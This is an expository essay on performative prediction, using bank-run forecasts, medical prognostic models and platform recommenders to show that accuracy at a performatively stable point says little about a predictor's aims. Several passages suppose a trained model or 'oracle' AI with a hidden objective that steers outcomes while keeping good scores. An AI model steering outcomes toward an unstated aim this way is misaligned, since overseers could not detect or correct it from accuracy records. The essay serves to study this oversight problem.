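# Why accuracy at a performatively stable point is weak evidence of a benign objective

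## Predictions that change what they predict

A bank run is a rush of depositors to take their money out before everyone else does. When a newspaper publishes the probability of a run at a particular bank, depositors read it, and their reaction can make a run more or less likely. A *performative prediction* is one whose announcement changes the distribution of what it predicts. For example, a lender that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that brought the subject into machine learning. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, gives an example of the opposite effect, in which a traffic service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

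When forecasts influence outcomes, a predictor (any system or person that issues forecasts) can be very accurate partly because the outcomes have adjusted to its forecasts. How much we can infer about the predictor's objective from that accuracy is a separate question. Answering it takes a little mathematics, most of which one worked example covers.

### A forecast of a bank run

The *reaction function* $f$ maps the announced probability $p$ of a run to the probability $f(p)$ that a run happens once $p$ is public. It captures everything that links publication to the outcome, including how many depositors read the forecast, how many believe it, and how nervous they already were. If nobody reads the newspaper, $f$ is constant.

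Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this reaction function for a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the run:

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The cubic is an invention for the sake of illustration; nobody fitted it to real depositors. Its useful feature is easy to check. At $p = 0.1$, $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$ one of the brackets is zero, the whole product vanishes, and $f(p) = p$. Mathematicians call such values *fixed points*. Announce 0.1 and the chance of a run is 0.1; announce 0.9 and it is 0.9. Anywhere else the announcement and the reality come apart:

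| Announced probability $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability $f(p)$ | 0.081 | 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.6 | 0.821 | 0.9 | 0.946 |

Alarming forecasts cause more alarm, so $f$ rises with $p$, apart from a negligible dip just above zero. It also stays close to $p$ throughout, with a maximum error of 0.081 when the newspaper prints $p = 0$. Even a number chosen at random would therefore be roughly right if the newspaper printed it.

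The example assumes that the same announcement always has the same effect. This would not hold if depositors remembered last month's false alarm, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count the assumption among the simplifications of the basic theory.

### Scoring a forecast

A *loss* measures how badly a forecast did, so lower is better. Let $y$ be 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the squared error $(y-p)^2$, so a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if there is a run and 0.09 if there is none. The *log score* is the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, $\log p$ after a run and $\log(1-p)$ otherwise, and higher is better. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

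Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report its true belief, provided that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. For the Brier score the reason fits on one line. If the run has a fixed probability $q$, the expected loss from announcing $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero at $p = q$ and positive everywhere else. The remaining $q(1-q)$ comes from the event's uncertainty, and no report can reduce it. Because the true probability $q$ is the only best report, the rule is *strictly* proper, as is the log score.

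The proviso matters because replacing the fixed $q$ with $f(p)$ turns the leftover term into $f(p)(1-f(p))$, which changes with the report. The forecaster can then influence how uncertain the event is, so honesty is no longer guaranteed.

A predictor is *calibrated* if, across many forecasts, events to which it gives probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats this as the minimum requirement for a valid probability forecast. If a thousand banks all follow the cubic above, a newspaper can be calibrated by announcing 0.1 for each, which leads to about a hundred runs, or by announcing 0.9 for each, which leads to about nine hundred.

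### Stable points and retraining

Most machine learning models make many different forecasts, and for these Perdomo and colleagues replace $f$ with a more general function, the *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}$. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Then $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data, including both the features of each case and the outcomes, that results from using the model. In the bank example, $\theta$ is the single number $p$, and $\mathcal{D}(p)$ is a biased coin that lands on "run" with probability $f(p)$.

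Write $L(\theta \mid \phi)$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ on the data that result from deploying model $\phi$, that is, on data drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable*, or a *stable point*, if

$$L(\theta_{PS} \mid \theta_{PS}) \le L(\theta \mid \theta_{PS}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

In words: take the data that the model's own deployment produced, hold them fixed, and let every rival model compete on them. None has a lower expected loss. A *performative optimum* $\theta_{PO}$ satisfies

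$$L(\theta_{PO} \mid \theta_{PO}) \le L(\theta \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Performative optimality compares models by their loss on the data each would produce if deployed. The right-hand side of its definition differs from that of performative stability by one subscript, but in general the two conditions pick out different models.

For a single probability forecast under a strictly proper rule, stability reduces to the fixed-point condition. Suppose the newspaper has announced $p^*$, so that runs now happen with probability $f(p^*)$. Hold that probability fixed and ask which report would score best against it. Strict propriety leaves one answer, $f(p^*)$ itself. The announced $p^*$ is therefore unbeatable on its own data exactly when $p^* = f(p^*)$. So the bank has three stable points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and no others, since the cubic has no other roots. (The argument needs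 a predictor that is free to report any probability. A model confined to straight lines can be the best straight line on its own data and still miss most of the outcomes.)

*Retraining* is the ordinary practice of fitting a model again when fresh data come in. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version, repeated risk minimisation, in which each new model is the exact best fit to the data that the previous one produced. For the single probability this is

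$$p_{t+1} = f(p_t)$$

The newspaper announces a run probability of 0.3, observes enough comparable cases to learn that runs follow 24.6% of the time, and then announces 0.246. The lower forecast makes runs rarer again, so the next forecast is 0.195, and the forecasts keep falling towards 0.1. A forecast that starts exactly at a stable point stays there, but whether it would return after a small change depends on the stable point.

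### Can a public forecast be correct?

Long before anyone wrote down a distribution map, economists argued about whether a public forecast could match the outcome it helped to cause. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 book on economic forecasting that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", in the translation that Friedman (2014) gives in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the first American forecasters. He compared the problem to the chase between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each tries to guess what the other will guess, with no natural place to stop. An economy has the same problem with more players. Lenel, Köster and Fritsche (2020) recall in *Futures Past* that Morgenstern also considered a forecast worthless if it did not come true.

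The sociologist Robert Merton worried about the opposite failure, forecasts that come true too easily. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue up, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank really is insolvent. Halley's comet, Merton remarks, keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers predict. Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires that the prophecy be false at the start and become true through the behaviour it provokes, and Merton saw what this does to a track record. The prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof", and the proof is worth very little, since the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. (Forecasts of Morgenstern's sort get a footnote, as "suicidal" prophecies.)

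In 1954, Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern formally in a study of how election forecasts move voters, and Grunberg and Modigliani did so in a study of prices, *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. All three proved that a correct public prediction exists whenever the reaction function is continuous and the quantity stays within bounds.

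The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single number a drawing is enough, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show. In a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the actual probability up the side, the two are equal on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge that stays within the square must touch this diagonal, and each point where it does is a forecast that comes true after publication. The bank's curve starts at 0.081, just above the lower left corner, ends at 0.946, just below the upper right corner, and crosses the diagonal three times.

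The argument that a correct forecast must exist fails if the probability of a bank run can jump as the forecast changes. Suppose any forecast below 0.5 makes depositors careless, so that the probability of a run is 0.8, while any forecast of 0.5 or more prompts a rescue that cuts it to 0.2. No forecast then matches the probability that results from it.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never find the correct prediction even though one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. More recently, Perdomo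 proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictors from observed outcomes, even when the reaction function is discontinuous, if the predictor may choose its forecasts partly at random.

So Morgenstern was too pessimistic, at least in principle. The pencil argument guarantees at least one crossing, but it doesn't limit how many there are or give any reason to prefer one correct forecast to another.

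### Accuracy, outcomes and aims

Suppose the newspaper announces a 0.9 probability of a run, and nine in ten such banks go on to suffer one. The records then show that the forecast was accurate. Whether the outcomes were good and what the predictor was aiming at are separate questions, though people tend to confuse them with the question of accuracy.

The outcomes were terrible. An announcement of 0.1 would have been just as accurate, and most of the banks would have survived. Perdomo uses the choice of loss to separate accuracy from preferences over outcomes. Squared error, $(p-y)^2$, rewards forecasts that match outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. A loss of $-y$ rewards the event itself regardless of the forecast, so if $y = 1$ denotes a run, it would suit someone who wants banks to fail.

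The newspaper might have printed 0.9 because runs had followed nine in ten of its earlier forecasts, all of which were also 0.9, or because its owner had bet against the banks. Its score would be the same either way, so the score doesn't reveal the newspaper's aim. A good outcome doesn't reveal it either, since an owner with a large holding of bank shares would have had reason to print 0.1.

*Honest forecasting* means reporting what one believes will happen once the report is known, without choosing the report for its effects. Oesterheld and colleagues use a weaker standard, which counts any fixed point as honest because users can rely on the number. They do not think this standard covers everything one might want. They worry about an expert that has an incentive to bring about, for example, more predictable outcomes, even if its predictions are approximately accurate. Their concern is with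 "oracle" AI, a proposed design in which a powerful system only makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own. Ideally, they would like such a system not to think about how to influence the world at all.

*Steering* means choosing a forecast because of the outcome or the score that announcing it will produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the word more narrowly, for lowering the loss by shifting the data instead of fitting them better, but a forecaster who cares about the outcome itself can influence it in the same way. Steering can be open and well-intentioned. Central banks that target inflation openly try to shape what people expect, and a chapter in *Futures Past* describes how their inflation forecasts help them do it.

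A *hidden objective* is an aim about outcomes that the predictor acts on but its designers neither specified nor know about. The newspaper owner's bet comes close, if the editors who commissioned the forecasts don't know about it. A trained model would have a hidden objective if its developers scored it only on Brier loss, but it favoured 0.9 over 0.1 because it favoured runs.

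## What a good score shows when the predictor shaped the data

Suppose the newspaper has settled on a forecast of 0.6. Runs follow 60% of these forecasts, and the average Brier loss is 0.24. To check whether another forecast would do better, an editor scores some alternatives on the same records. A forecast of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.49 and a forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, so the editor concludes that 0.6 is best. But if the newspaper had printed 0.1 or 0.9 all along, depositors would have behaved differently, and its average loss would have been 0.09 in either case.

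| Forecast | Loss on the records that 0.6 produced | Loss if the newspaper prints it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Performative stability depends only on the middle column, because it compares predictors on the data produced by the deployed predictor, not on the data each alternative would have produced. A million more forecasts of 0.6 would make the 60% figure more precise but would still leave the right-hand column blank.

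Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) make the same comparison in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, where they say that people who voice their ideas in an echo chamber get reassurance but learn little about whether those ideas are reasonable elsewhere. One can easily check stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, and confirming that the current model does as well. Optimality can't be checked this way, because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once deployed.

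### Stronger tests of accuracy

Perhaps average loss is just too crude a measure. A newspaper that prints 0.3 for every bank could be calibrated overall even if half of the small banks suffer runs and only a tenth of the large ones do. *Multicalibration* rules this out. It requires calibration within every group in some chosen collection, so that among small banks with a forecast of 0.3, three in ten suffer a run, and likewise among large banks. Perdomo writes the requirement in a more general form:

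$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

Here $x$ is what the predictor knows about a case, $p$ is its forecast, $y$ is the outcome, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Each $c$ is a test that assigns a weight to each case. A test that equals 1 everywhere only compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is all that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani required. A test that equals 1 for small banks with a forecast of 0.3, and 0 otherwise, checks only that group. A larger collection $\mathcal{C}$ of tests is harder to pass.

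*Outcome indistinguishability* compares the real records with a fake copy, which replaces each real outcome with the toss of a coin that lands "run" with the predicted probability $p$. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no test in a fixed collection can distinguish the real records from the fake ones. For yes-or-no events, this is equivalent to multicalibration with a matching set of tests.

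A weather forecaster who passed such tests would have captured everything about the weather that the tests could detect. When forecasts shape outcomes, a predictor can also pass because its forecasts changed the outcomes to match. Perdomo remarks that someone who saw only the records might think the predictor had no influence on the data and was simply very good.

Perdomo shows that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictors, however outcomes react to forecasts. The result also covers these stronger tests, provided that forecasts do not affect the features of cases. The proof first solves a harder problem, a game in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Whatever the opponent does, existing algorithms keep the running total of $c(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)$ to order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds for every test, so the average error per round goes to zero. The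 same bound holds when depositors react to a forecast, because the opponent could have chosen the outcomes they produce.

One of these algorithms, K29, weights each of its past errors by how similar that case and forecast are to the present ones. It then outputs a forecast at which the weighted errors cancel, if there is one. Running it for $n$ rounds yields $n$ forecasting rules, and the finished predictor picks one at random each time. For a fixed set of tests, its miscalibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the best possible rate even when forecasts have no influence.

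Perdomo then proves that a predictor that passes the right tests is performatively stable. For squared error the argument has three steps:

1. The predictor's loss on the real records is within $\varepsilon$ of its loss on the fake copy. Otherwise the loss itself would tell the two apart.
2. On the fake copy every forecast is the true probability, because the forecast set the bias of the coin. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so no rival does better there.
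3. Each rival's loss on the fake copy is also within $\varepsilon$ of its loss on the real records.

So no rival beats the predictor by more than $2\varepsilon$ on the real records, which means the predictor is stable up to a small error. Perdomo concludes that calibration algorithms naturally lead to stability, not optimality. A predictor can reach a stable point by passing more demanding tests of accuracy, but this doesn't solve the editor's problem.

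### A calibrated predictor with nearly the worst possible loss

How bad can a predictor be if it passes all these tests? Perdomo answers with an event whose reaction function is

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The curve jumps over the diagonal at 0.5, so no single forecast comes true exactly. Let the predictor toss a fair coin and announce either 0.5 or a number just above it, $0.5 + \alpha$. After a forecast of 0.5 the event happens 51% of the time, one point too often. After the slightly higher forecast it happens about 49% of the time, one point too rarely. For any test $c$, the combined error is

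$$\mathbb{E}[c(p)(y-p)] = 0.005\,\big(c(0.5) - c(0.5+\alpha)\big)$$

If $c$ is continuous, its values at two neighbouring forecasts are nearly equal, and the error goes to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. The predictor therefore passes every continuous test to any desired precision.

The calibrated predictor's expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%, and its forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. If it had announced 0, the event would happen 1% of the time and the expected squared error would be 0.01. Announcing 1 would also give an error of 0.01, but if the event is a bank run, it would cause 98 more runs per hundred banks than announcing 0. The calibrated predictor's forecast of even odds is correct only because it keeps announcing that forecast.

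The informal version of the theorem covers all bounded tests, but the formal version covers only those that are continuous in the forecast. The difference matters a little, because a test that separated forecasts of exactly 0.5 from those just above it would find a one-point error in each group. Detecting that error through the noise would take roughly ten thousand records per group. Even then, the test would not help anyone choose a better forecast, because announcing 0 or 1 is also wrong by one point. The calibration error is therefore the same for a loss of 0.25 as for a loss of 0.01.

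One might blame the jump in $g$ for all this. But Miller and colleagues had already found a smooth example with exactly one stable point, which has the highest *performative risk* of any model. (Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, $L(\theta \mid \theta)$.) In a one-dimensional version, the data sit at $z = \varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures how strongly the data follow the model, and the loss is

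$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$$

Take $\beta = \gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and any $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The best fit to data at $z$ is $\theta = z$, so each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, and $\theta$ converges to 0, the only stable point. The performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$.

A model with $\theta = 0.8$ puts the data at 0.6 and has a loss of $-0.16$. On those data, a new model with $\theta = 0.6$ would have a loss of $-0.18$, so retraining appears to help. But deploying the new model moves the data to 0.45, where its loss is $-0.09$. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the old data but raises the loss after deployment, until the model reaches the worst value available.

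This happens whenever $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge. Allowing larger values of $\theta$ can make the gap between the stable point and the optimum arbitrarily large. The paper that founded the field proved that stable points and optima lie within a certain distance of each other. In this example that bound is 1.5 and the actual distance is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Still, the loss here is an abstract function, not a measure of forecasting error, so Perdomo's example is more informative for a newspaper.

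How strongly the world reacts to the predictor also limits which guarantees are available at a stable point. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies forecasts that are sets of outcomes, which should contain the true outcome, say, 90% of the time. For a bank, the possible sets are "run", "no run" and "either", and the last is always correct but gives no information. Let $L$ be the largest change in the distribution of the data per unit change in the predictor. If $L < 1$, valid and informative sets are possible at the stable point, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 at $L = 0.5$ and 100 at $L = 0.9$. If $L \ge 1$, no procedure can guarantee valid and informative sets in every environment.

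The impossibility proof uses two worlds. In one, the event is always slightly more likely than the forecast, and in the other slightly less likely. Records from the two look almost identical at any given forecast. Yet the stable point of one is close to 1 and that of the other close to 0, so a set that suits one world fails in the other. (Perdomo's guarantee survives strong reactions because it promises something else, the average calibration of a randomised predictor.)

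The bank's reaction function has a maximum slope of about 1.25, which is above the threshold. This means that no method can issue valid sets for all banks whose depositors are this reactive, though one may still work for this bank. In any case, the guarantee concerns coverage, and at the stable point 0.9, the set "run" contains the true outcome exactly 90% of the time.

### Learning and steering

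A predictor can lower its loss by fitting the world better or by making the world easier to fit. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate the two with a simple identity. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is the one that would replace it, then

$$L(\theta \mid \theta) = \underbrace{L(\theta \mid \phi)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{L(\theta \mid \theta) - L(\theta \mid \phi)}_{\text{steering}}$$

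The learning term is the new model's loss on the existing data, which ordinary training minimises. The steering term is the change in that loss when the data shift in response to the new model.

Suppose the newspaper moves its forecast from 0.6 to 0.9. The learning term rises from 0.24 to 0.33, because runs happen only 60% of the time in the existing records. The steering term is $0.09 - 0.33 = -0.24$, which more than offsets this increase. A forecast of 1 does better still. Its loss is 0.40 on the existing records, but once the newspaper prints it, runs happen 94.6% of the time and the loss falls to 0.054. This forecast is the performative optimum for the bank under the Brier score. It is not a stable point or quite accurate, and it produces more runs than any other forecast.

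The "steering" term in this identity measures how much the shift in the data helped the predictor, whether or not anyone chose the forecast for that purpose.

Hardt and colleagues developed the idea for digital platforms, where both ways of lowering the loss are worth money. A video platform earns more if it predicts better what people will watch. It can also reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their audiences become more predictable, or recommend addictive content that keeps viewers watching. How much it gains from such tactics depends on how far it can move people, which the paper calls *performative power*:

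$$P = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}\big(z(u), z_a(u)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the population, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the firm, $z(u)$ is person $u$'s current data, and $z_a(u)$ is what the data would be if the firm took action $a$. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause, so a newspaper without readers has a power of zero. If the newspaper now prints 0.6, switching to 0 would cut the share of banks with runs from 60% to about 8%. If the calmer forecast causes no new runs, it changes the outcome for about 52 banks in a hundred, and the newspaper's power is about 0.52.

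The paper proves that performative power, $P$, limits the gain from steering. Under regularity conditions on the loss, the performative risk of the model that best fits the current data exceeds that of the performative optimum by at most a constant times $P$. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm without performative power to a price-taker in economics, which can only do its best under current conditions. Competition reduces this power, and in their simple market model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can both end up with none.

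An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the firm's goal or methods. Since the definition takes the largest effect over all possible actions, the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound. For a recommender system, Hardt and colleagues suggest measuring how much an item's position on the screen affects how many people click on it. If performative power is close to zero, influence can't account for much of the firm's accuracy score. If it is high, influence might account for much of the score, but this isn't certain because a firm can have power without using it.

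### Accurate models that harm patients

Medicine has the clearest worked-out cases of forecasts that remain accurate while doing damage. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that doctors use to decide whom to treat. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. The model predicts the probability of an outcome from a feature with two values, and doctors then treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so one group is treated and the other is not. The mix of patients stays the same throughout.

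The usual measure of such a model is its *discrimination*, how well it separates patients who will have the outcome from those who will not. The *AUC* (area under the curve) measures this as the chance that a random patient with the outcome got a higher forecast than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and *harmful* to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than under the old policy.

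Let $\tau(x)$ be the amount by which treatment changes the probability of the outcome in group $x$, and let $\pi_0(x)$ and $\pi_1(x)$ be 1 if doctors treat the group before and after deployment, respectively, and 0 if they do not. The formal conditions are then short:

- If $\tau(x) \ge 0$ in both groups, and no outcome is certain in either, the model is self-fulfilling. If $\tau(x) < 0$ in both groups, it is not.
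- If the outcome is desirable, the model harms group $x$ exactly when $(\pi_1(x) - \pi_0(x))\,\tau(x) < 0$, meaning that doctors withdraw a treatment that helped or introduce one that hurt. If the outcome is undesirable, the inequality reverses.

A model can easily satisfy both when a treatment helps, all patients used to get it, and the model leads doctors to withhold it from those with poor prospects.

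Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

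In a hypothetical example of what happens to the scores, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Six-month survival is 70% for slow tumours with or without radiotherapy, and for fast tumours it is 50% with radiotherapy and 30% without. Doctors give radiotherapy to patients whose forecast chance of surviving six months is above 0.6.

| | Everyone treated | Model deployed | Model retrained |
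|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast survival, slow / fast | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Actual survival, slow / fast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier loss | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Deaths within six months | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Deployment raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70, because survival in the two groups has moved further apart. The Brier loss does not change. Only the calibration suffers, since half of the fast group should survive according to the model and only 30% do. Retraining, the standard remedy for a model that has drifted, corrects the forecast to 0.3. The doctors still withhold treatment, 30% still survive, and the model is now at a stable point, perfectly calibrated and with a lower loss than it ever had. Twenty more patients have died. (Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a single deployment; the retraining is an extension of their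 example.)

Nobody wanted the twenty extra deaths. The medical centre hoped to spare dying patients some side effects, and the model was an ordinary fit to past records. The treatment rule accounts for all of the extra deaths, so we need not suppose that the model had any aim. Accurate forecasts can do harm without a hidden objective, so harm alone does not establish one.

A higher AUC can be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before. In this setting only one group's treatment changes. If the AUC rises, then either the patients with good prospects are doing better or the patients with poor prospects are doing worse. Knowing the old policy tells us which. The results of van Amsterdam and colleagues fit in a small table, which leaves out cases where the AUC does not change:

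| Predicted outcome | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, so doctors treat patients with high forecasts | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Desirable, so doctors treat patients with high forecasts | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, so doctors treat patients with high forecasts | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, so doctors treat patients with high forecasts | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

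Half of the cases in which accuracy falls are therefore successes. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, and fifteen fewer people have heart attacks. A hospital that monitored only discrimination might withdraw the model.

Calibration gives a sharper result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the historical data and still calibrated after deployment, it has made no difference to outcomes. With one forecast per group, calibration both before and after deployment means that the forecast equals both the group's old outcome rate and its new one, so the two rates are the same. The difference between them is $(\pi_1(x) - \pi_0(x))\,\tau(x)$, so either the treatment did not change or the change had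 no effect.

A stable point offers only calibration measured after deployment, which does not support that conclusion. The retrained radiotherapy model is calibrated in this sense, but comparing it with the older records, in which 50% of the fast group survived, reveals the harm. Such a comparison can miss harm when many kinds of patient share a forecast, because benefits to some could cancel harm to others. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing only two groups.

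Most of the evidence so far concerns how this can happen, not how often it happens in real hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, but they simulated a range of treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme assumptions. The conditions for this do exist in practice. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

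*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO (a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates blood outside the body) for patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. If the model excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival might worsen, which would confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, nobody would notice, because none of them would be getting it.

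*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts models of mortality with models of hospital readmission. A forecast of death can come true because it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, while a forecast of readmission can prove false because it prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The mortality model would look better if the two were judged only by their accuracy after deployment.

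### Measuring what the forecasts do

Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the monitoring plans of American and European medical regulators centre on predictive performance. They recommend measuring the model's effect on patients instead, ideally with a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. But developers keep updating their models, and a hospital can't run a new trial for every version.

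*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by using data from an earlier trial to put upper and lower limits on the average outcome under a model that no trial has tested. The main assumption, *counterfactual correctness*, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have. A further assumption is that people trust a model more when it has a good record on similar cases, and that this trust helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong.

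Suppose the new model correctly flags a patient whom the trial's models missed. Under the main assumption, this patient should do at least as well as similar patients did under the models that missed them, which gives a lower limit. When the new model is wrong where one of the trial's models was right, the same reasoning gives an upper limit. Where neither assumption applies, the method uses the best and worst possible outcomes as the limits.

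Trial data can also show that the assumption of counterfactual correctness is false. It is false if two models in the trial made different predictions for some group of cases and outcomes were better under the model that was wrong. Passing this check does not prove the assumption, because the check compares averages and a future model might behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method in a simulation that used data from an experiment on bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model that raised many more alerts than the one in the simulated trial, the method gave limits of 0.43 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.73. An earlier method gave an interval more than twice as wide. For a newly built risk score, the limits narrowed to 0.62 and 0.74, and the true value was again 0.73. The simulation tests the calculation more than the assumptions, because the simulated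 judges responded more strongly to alerts from more precise models, much as the method assumes.

The method also assumes that the prediction does not affect what it predicts, which is reasonable for diagnosis. Whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on a model's reading of the X-ray, and giving a radiologist the right answer will usually not make their work worse. The assumption fails for the newspaper and for the radiotherapy model, whose forecast of 0.3 became correct only because doctors acted on it.

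## When more than one stable point exists

The bank has three stable points because its reaction function is steep in the middle. A simple condition rules this out. Suppose that, for some number $k$ below 1, changing the forecast never changes the true probability by more than $k$ times as much:

$$|f(p)-f(q)| \le k\,|p-q| \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

For a smooth curve, this means the slope stays between $-k$ and $k$. If $p$ and $q$ were both stable, the left-hand side would equal $|p-q|$, and the inequality could hold only if $p = q$, so there is at most one stable point. Retraining converges to it because each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $k$. With $k = 0.5$, ten rounds cut an error of 0.4 to less than 0.0004. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to a single number.

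When the forecast is a single number, whether there is only one stable point depends on the direction of the reaction as well as its size. A falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once, however steep it is, so a forecast that people counteract, such as a report that a road is clear, never has two stable points. (Retraining may still fail to reach the one it has. If the slope there is $-1.5$, each correction overshoots by more than the last.) A smooth curve that meets the diagonal twice has an average slope of 1 between those points, so unless it runs along the diagonal, its slope exceeds 1 somewhere between them. Several separate stable points therefore require reactions that reinforce the forecast more than one for one, at least over some range.

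Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for whole models, using three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.
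- The *joint smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, per unit change in either the parameters or the data.
- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a minimum curvature. As a function of the parameters, the loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as the bowl $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. When the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the loss's curvature is at least $\gamma$, its lowest point then moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. This ratio, which later papers call $\rho$, corresponds to $k$.

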